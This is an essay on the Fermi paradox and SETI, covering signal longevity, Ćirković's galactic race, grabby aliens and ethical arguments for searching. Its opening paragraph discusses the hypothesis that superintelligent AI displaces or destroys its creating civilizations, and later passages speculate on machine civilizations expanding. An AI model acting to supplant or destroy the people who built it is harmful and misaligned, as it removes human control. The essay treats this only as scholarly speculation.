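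AI is now a popular candidate for a late filter. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed that civilizations usually develop superintelligent AI before they settle other planets, and that it ends them within 100 to 200 years of their becoming detectable. Even on optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence, that would leave only one or two civilizations in the Galaxy using radio at any time. The usual objection is that machines that had displaced their makers could spread through the Galaxy themselves, and we would see them. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an online essay about "unfriendly" AI, quotes Hanson making this objection and adds that anyone who thinks such AI is the main danger should expect most of the filter to be behind us. Some readers replied that machines traveling at almost the speed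 of light would give no warning, but it would still be odd that none had reached us in billions of years. Garrett grants that machines would be well suited to space travel, so his proposal requires them to perish too, perhaps in a nuclear war set off by military AI. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests instead that machines never become conscious and stop working once their makers die out. But a probe could copy itself without being conscious, as plants do. Even if AI is a poor explanation of the silence, it could well destroy us.

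### Would we find an old civilization or a dying one?

Sagan's expectation that a sender would be much older than us has some support. In *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures*, Balbi and Ćirković (2021) considered how long a technosignature (any sign of technology that astronomers could detect from afar) must last for us to have a fair chance of seeing it. Light crosses the Galaxy in about 100,000 years, so we can no longer see any technosignature in the Galaxy that ended longer ago than that. In a Galaxy 10 billion years old, a technosignature that lasts 1,000 years has almost certainly either ended already or not yet begun.

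For one such sign to be visible now within 1,000 light-years of us, about 10 million must have appeared there over the Galaxy's history, roughly one for every star. Only 10,000 are needed if signs last a million years, and ten if they last a billion. Balbi and Ćirković also simulated a million signs lasting up to a billion years, with each tenfold range of durations equally likely. Nearly all the detectable signs lasted at least a million years, and their median age was over 100 million years. Balbi and Ćirković admit that such long-lived signs may not exist.

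The larger problem for Ćirković's earlier argument is that a sign can outlast its makers. The Voyager probes may still be drifting through space millions of years from now, whether or not anyone is left on Earth. Balbi and Ćirković think a significant fraction of the signs we could detect may come from extinct civilizations. Finding an ancient, abandoned beacon would show that a civilization had been able to build one, but not that it had survived its other technologies.

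They consider short-lived signs hopeless to look for unless some process made civilizations appear across the Galaxy at about the same time. The phase-transition model describes such a process. If every civilization within 1,000 light-years had appeared in the last 200 million years, about 200,000 of the thousand-year signs would be enough, instead of 10 million. Ćirković's explanation of the silence therefore makes it easier to find a civilization no older than ours, but finding one would not reassure us about our own survival.

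Balbi and Ćirković left brightness out of their calculation. Kipping (2025) included it in *The Eschatian Hypothesis* and reached a gloomier conclusion. Astronomers often find extreme cases first. For example, the first confirmed planets outside the solar system orbit a pulsar, the remnant of an exploded star, but only eight of the 6,052 planets known by December 2025 do. Kipping likewise expects the first civilization we find to be unusually "loud" and perhaps close to its end.

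A source that is four times as bright is visible from twice as far away, and so throughout eight times the volume. In general, the volume grows as the luminosity to the power of 3/2. If civilizations are loud for a fraction η of their time on average, we should find loud ones first when

(loud luminosity / quiet luminosity)^(3/2) × η > 1.

If η is one in a million, a loud civilization has to be more than 10,000 times as bright as a quiet one. A civilization that lasts 10,000 years would have to release, in about four days, 1 percent of all the energy it ever uses.

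This requirement is hard to meet. Kipping's example of a loud phase is a global nuclear war, but 1 percent of 10,000 years' energy use is a century's worth, and the world's nuclear weapons hold less energy than people use in a month. A war might still stand out in a kind of radiation that civilizations otherwise hardly emit.

Duration and brightness both affect what we find. If four-day flares and million-year beacons were equally common, the flares would have to be about 200,000 times as bright for us to detect as many of them. We could detect either kind first, so a discovery would not be reassuring in itself. Ćirković needs a sign that is old and that somebody is still maintaining.

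### Where the searches stand

Counts of planets with life and with technology would say more about the filter than a single discovery. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, calculated how many planets astronomers would have to examine. To be confident, with probability c, that no more than a fraction η of planets have some feature, they need to look at

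log(1 − c) / log(1 − η)

planets and find it on none of them. About 60 lifeless planets would show with 95 percent confidence that at most 5 percent have detectable life. If all 60 had life and none had technology, at most 5 percent of living planets would have detectable technology.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues would celebrate if technology turned out to be widespread, because it would mean that many civilizations had learned to manage their energy use. If life were common and technology absent, they would place the filter in our recent past or, more worryingly, in our near future. They add that the phase-transition model would also fit this result.

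But finding no technology would be hard to interpret, because a survey would observe each planet at only one moment. Earth has had life for roughly 4 billion years and radio for little more than a century. Even if every living planet eventually produced a civilization that lasted 10,000 years, only about one in 400,000 would have one at any given time. A survey of 60 planets could rule out technology that is both common and very long-lived, but it could not show whether civilizations die out quickly or never arise.

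No telescope can yet carry out such a survey. The largest design that Haqq-Misra and colleagues considered, with a mirror 15 meters across, could have examined about 60 rocky planets whose distance from their stars might allow liquid water. NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory, which would look for gases such as oxygen and methane, was still only planned in mid-2026, according to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*.

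In the meantime, there are a few disputed hints of life. In September 2025, scientists working with NASA's Perseverance rover reported that a Martian rock contains minerals and organic matter in a pattern that microbes can produce on Earth. Chemistry without life might also explain the pattern, and the sample is still on Mars. Earlier that year, astronomers at Cambridge reported signs of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that on Earth comes mainly from living things, in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b. Others who analyzed the same data found no convincing evidence of the gas. The possible traces of life in a Martian meteorite that Hanson discussed in 1998 are a reason for caution, because most scientists have since rejected them.

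Searches for extraterrestrial technology have found nothing and have covered very little. In 1978, Sagan estimated that astronomers had examined fewer than 1,000 stars and done about 0.1% of the necessary work. Garrett cites a Breakthrough Listen survey that targeted 1,327 nearby stars in one range of radio frequencies. He notes that large radio telescopes cover only a tiny patch of sky at a time, and that stray radio emissions like ours would be very hard to detect even from neighboring stars.

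Hearing nothing so far is weak evidence, whether one takes it as good news, as Hanson does, or as bad news, as Sagan did. Spahn and Teufl's simulations also suggest this.

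## Whether other civilizations are rivals we need to know about

Ćirković wrote that nobody outside science fiction had investigated his third reason for supporting SETI. If explosions held back complex life across the Galaxy until recently, the Galaxy has only just opened to settlement, and several civilizations should be ready to begin at about the same time. He compared them to runners who start from slightly different places when the pistol goes off. They would compete for the Galaxy's matter and energy, a finite supply that a civilization can turn into new lives and whatever else it values. Anything we learn about our competitors could help us, so he described SETI, "very loosely", as a new form of intelligence gathering.

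By "rival", Ćirković meant any civilization that may affect us, for better or worse. It might use up resources we wanted, resist our settlements, cooperate, or submit. He hoped the competition would resemble fair sport and bring out humanity's best abilities, though he granted that it might also have something in common with the European scramble for colonies.

Ćirković also complained that Bostrom had treated hostile contact too lightly. Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* that we would probably not run into aliens any time soon, and that if we met hostile ones in the distant future, we would by then occupy so much space that they would need a long time to conquer us. Ćirković called this "lackluster" and said that a debate on existential risks should leave no loose ends. The complaint is fair if Ćirković's model is right, because we might then meet a rival before we had spread anywhere.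 But the evidence for the model is poor, and without it Bostrom had less reason to discuss the danger at length.

Ćirković ended the argument with a consolation. If many civilizations are about to expand, someone will fill the Galaxy with life and intelligence and turn its resources into something of value, even if humans destroy themselves. He admitted that transhumanists might find this bleak.

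### How close would the race be?

A ship traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light needs 10 million years to cross the Galaxy. Bostrom's estimate is 20 million, which allows for stops to build more probes. If intelligence takes about 200 million years to evolve after a burst, as Annis guessed, a civilization that needed 10 percent less time than its neighbors would start 20 million years ahead. It could have settled the whole Galaxy by the time they were ready to begin.

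Suppose evolution restarts on a thousand planets at the same moment and takes 200 million years on average to produce a civilization, with a standard deviation of 20 million. The first civilization would typically appear about 65 million years before the average one, and only a few others would appear within 10 million years of the first. If the first one spread, most of the others would never evolve, because settlers would already be living on their planets. Ćirković makes a similar point in a footnote, saying that we could not have arisen long after the Galaxy filled up, for the same reason that nobody expects to find an unknown Stone Age tribe in present-day Europe. So if civilizations expand, we must be one of the earliest, and our rivals are probably few and separated from us by millions of years.

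Potential rivals are awkward targets for SETI. A civilization a million years behind us has no transmitters to detect. One that began to spread a million years ago at 1 percent of light speed would hold at most about 4 percent of the Galaxy's disk, and knowing which part would be useful. But at 10 percent, it would have had time to reach the whole disk.

Settlement could also be much slower. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) considers settlers who wait for another star to drift close before they travel. If each settled system sends out two missions, about 35 rounds are enough to settle 100 billion stars. If those rounds are spread over 4.5 billion years, each trip needs to cover only about 0.15 light-years. At that pace, a lead of 20 million years would hardly matter, although a faster competitor could overtake everyone.

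Signals from other stars are centuries or millennia old when they arrive, but they travel faster than ships. If a civilization 1,000 light-years away set out toward us at 1 percent of light speed, we could see signs of its departure 99,000 years before it arrived. At 99 percent of light speed, we would have ten years' warning. This is the strongest argument for SETI as a source of strategic information. Ćirković says that people who never search will learn of a rival only when it arrives, and by then they will be "hopelessly lagging".

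But information is strategically useful only if it could change a decision, and Ćirković doesn't name one that it would change. Nobody can launch a settlement ship today, and in 2002 he had already urged humanity to settle space early, with or without competitors. Knowing about a rival might affect where our descendants went first, whether they tried to negotiate and how much they spent on defense. But those decisions are a long way off, and searching a few centuries from now would inform them almost as well unless the rival was very near or very fast.

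### Secrecy and deception

A referee objected that competition for the Galaxy might favor civilizations that keep quiet, which would make SETI harder and could explain why we have heard from no one. Ćirković found the idea intriguing but too speculative to judge. He replied that the activities of a civilization settling the Galaxy should be detectable even if it sent as few messages as possible.

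This reply weakens Ćirković's case. If large-scale settlement is hard to hide, the absence of any sign of it suggests that no nearby rival has expanded very far. The reply is also hard to reconcile with his later view that the most advanced civilizations would be nearly invisible.

Settlement doesn't have to be conspicuous, either. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* estimates that a square-kilometer solar collector in space gathers enough energy in less than half a day to accelerate a 10-kilogram probe to 1 percent of light speed. A civilization could reach all of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years by launching one probe a year for 10,000 years. We could easily miss that from a distance. The paper concludes that probably no old civilization capable of this ever arose within reach of us, since some of its probes should be in or near the solar system.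 But astronomers have barely searched the solar system for objects of that size, so the apparent absence of probes is not strong evidence.

Listening for other civilizations doesn't reveal our presence, but transmitting might. Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, play down the danger, arguing that an advanced civilization could detect us whether we "shout out or shut up". That is probably true in the long run. But while oxygen in our atmosphere has been a detectable sign of life for more than a billion years, signs of industry have traveled only a couple of hundred light-years, so observers in most of the Galaxy cannot yet know that anyone here has technology.

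Receiving a message could be risky too. A rival might lie about its strength or location, or send instructions for a machine that would serve the rival's interests. Sagan hoped for advice on surviving our dangerous technologies, but we would have to decide whether to trust it. Anyone who treats SETI as intelligence gathering should expect some deception, a possibility Ćirković does not discuss. Unintended traces such as waste heat would be better evidence than a message because they are harder to fake.

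### Would anyone want the Galaxy?

In 2003, Ćirković based the race on a premise he took from his opponents, whom he called "contact pessimists", that interstellar travel is possible and at least some civilizations will attempt it. This is a fair way to argue with them, since anyone who expects civilizations to spread, and so finds the silence puzzling, has some reason to worry about competitors. The argument gives no such reason to someone who thinks civilizations do not spread.

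The argument that civilizations would expand rests on competition. Hanson notes that when imperial China closed itself to exploration, other peoples explored instead. He expects that even people who spend their lives in virtual reality would want more matter and energy for better computers, and would spread out to protect themselves against local disasters. He thinks that to stop this, a government would have to control reproduction, economic growth and even the spread of ideas everywhere. Bostrom adds that a civilization content to stay home might change its mind after 50,000 years, a negligible delay on a cosmic timescale.

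In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković replied that advanced civilizations would be closer to his city-state than to his empire-state, though he admitted both models were extreme. If a city-state devoted to computing spread too far, its parts could no longer work together efficiently, because a round-trip message to even the nearest star takes more than eight years. It might fetch resources from neighboring systems, but it would bring them home.

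Ćirković argued that machines and uploaded minds would lack a biological urge to spread and would not need new stars for energy. Fusion releases less than 1 percent of a star's mass as energy, while the gravity of the dense remnant the star leaves behind could supply at least ten times as much. Conquest is expensive, as Spain and Portugal found, and settlers would contaminate or destroy any life on other planets. He also feared that an empire could turn its large military forces on its own citizens.

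The energy argument shows that a civilization can stay home for a very long time, but not that all its members will want to. The political argument may even work against Ćirković, because if Hanson is right about what it takes to stop every faction from leaving, a city-state needs the sort of total control that Ćirković hoped it would avoid.

It is hard to say what such beings would want. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) argued that we probably live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence is artificial. He reasoned that a technological civilization either dies out early or replaces its biological members within about a thousand years. If such civilizations can last a billion years, only about one in a million is still biological at any given time. The proportion would be higher in Ćirković's race, where no civilization has had a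 billion years. But even among civilizations that last 10 million years, only about one in 10,000 would still be in its first thousand years.

Dick based his forecast on his Intelligence Principle, which holds that a society that can improve its knowledge and intelligence will do so, and that failing to would endanger it. He expected machines to be more interested in receiving signals from beings like us than in sending any, and thought they might study us without making contact. The machines could live far from any planet because they would tolerate vacuum and radiation. He conceded that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution even for Earth, so his forecast is extrapolation.

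We can't tell from the principle whether machines would spread. Ćirković quotes it in support of his city-state, but Miletić (2015), in *Extraterrestrial artificial intelligences and humanity's cosmic future*, uses it to argue that every intelligent species will try to survive by leaving its planet, and will send intelligent probes because space is deadly to living things. People who expect AI to make the decisions also disagree. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI might see little point in large-scale expansion if the main motives for it are prestige and romance. The paper replies that a few distant outposts are sensible insurance. Hanson and Bostrom have the easier side of this argument, since they need only an occasional civilization to expand.

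If Ćirković was right in 2008, there is no race for the Galaxy, but he also loses the consolation that others will fill it with life when we are gone. There would still be a strategic reason to search, because humans who planned to settle other stars would want to know whether an older civilization was likely to stop them. Ćirković expected city-states to watch the Galaxy closely and thought they might restrain would-be empires, but he also thought they would be the hardest civilizations for us to detect.

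### Grabby aliens

Hanson later developed a version of the race that doesn't depend on gamma-ray bursts. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they control and stop only where they meet one another.

Hanson and colleagues began by asking why we appeared so early in the universe's history. If life has to get through n hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Some small stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so nearly all civilizations ought to appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues suggest that they won't, because grabby civilizations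 will have taken all the space by then. Any civilization that evolves in unclaimed space must therefore appear before that happens.

The model of grabby civilizations has three parameters. The history of life on Earth provides an estimate of the number of hard steps, and the date at which we appeared provides an estimate of how often grabby civilizations appear. The third parameter is the speed at which they spread. If they spread slowly, we should see the regions they have altered, many of which would look larger in the sky than the full Moon. If they spread at close to the speed of light, they have already overrun nearly every place from which we could have seen them. Since we see no such regions, they probably spread at more than half the speed of light.

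On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues cite a later paper by Ćirković and Vukotić on the phase transition, and note that hard steps alone can make civilizations much more common now than they were long ago. So civilizations still start close together in time, but our potential rivals are in distant galaxies.

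Starting early matters much less in this race. Suppose our descendants expand at half the speed of light and meet a rival in 500 million years. If they set out a million years late, they would lose only about 0.3 percent of the volume they would otherwise have occupied, ignoring the expansion of space. They would learn nothing about such a rival by searching nearby stars for radio signals.

The model is also discouraging about quieter neighbors. If quiet civilizations last a million years on average, we should expect even one other to have existed in our Galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 of them for every grabby one. We should expect one to be active there now only if the ratio exceeds ten million. But the higher the ratio, the smaller the share of quiet civilizations that ever become grabby, and our own chance of doing so is presumably just as small.

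Much depends on whether we really are early. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) argues that M-dwarfs, the small stars that make up about three-quarters of all stars, are unlikely to host observers like us. That would remove most of the long future in which other civilizations were supposed to appear. Hanson and colleagues had already replied to this sort of objection that life might take a very different path on, say, an ocean planet. They also calculated that with six hard steps we would be among the earliest 11 percent even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. But that is a mild coincidence, which hardly needs other civilizations to explain it. And if there were no hard steps, as Mills and colleagues suggest, the formula behind the puzzle would not apply.

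*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) raises a different difficulty, which is that the hypothesis puts us in an empty region of a universe that is largely full. This conflicts with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. The paper adds that astronomers could test the hypothesis by looking for engineering in other galaxies. Hanson and colleagues suggest looking for faint circular borders on the sky in case the engineering has made changes too subtle for anyone to have noticed so far.

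### A moral duty to search

By 2022 Ćirković was also defending SETI on ethical grounds. Ćirković and Katić argue that it is good to support SETI because it is good to seek moral education, beings morally superior to us could provide it, some of these beings may live on other planets, and SETI is the way to communicate with them. By "morally superior" they mean that these beings reason about right and wrong and always act on their conclusions, which humans often fail to do.

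This shows at most that SETI is praiseworthy. Many praiseworthy things are not duties, and a tiny chance of moral instruction would not justify much expense. To establish a duty to pursue SETI, Ćirković and Katić need such teachers to be reasonably likely. They argue that a civilization can survive for long only if it learns to control its aggression, so the old civilizations we might find have probably become morally better.

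They are right that a civilization needs more than luck to survive for very long. One with a 1 percent chance of destroying itself each century has practically no chance of lasting a million years, so a civilization that old must have reduced the danger somehow. But it could have done so through surveillance and force. In 2008 Ćirković thought global totalitarianism was the most persistent threat to advanced civilizations. A society that had learned to live at peace with itself might also be indifferent to outsiders.

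Ćirković and Katić's second argument also involves rivals, but it doesn't rely on the phase transition. If human values are unique in the universe, they say, we need to protect humanity and find out how many resources it can use "before our rivals do". If others share our values, we should search for them because we could learn from them.

This division exposes a problem with the consolation Ćirković offered in 2003. If other civilizations would create the same things we value, it hardly matters who wins the race. If they wouldn't, losing would be a disaster, and knowing that somebody else had filled the Galaxy would be no comfort. He can claim both that the race matters and that another civilization's success would console us only if we value alien lives, but less than the lives of our own descendants.
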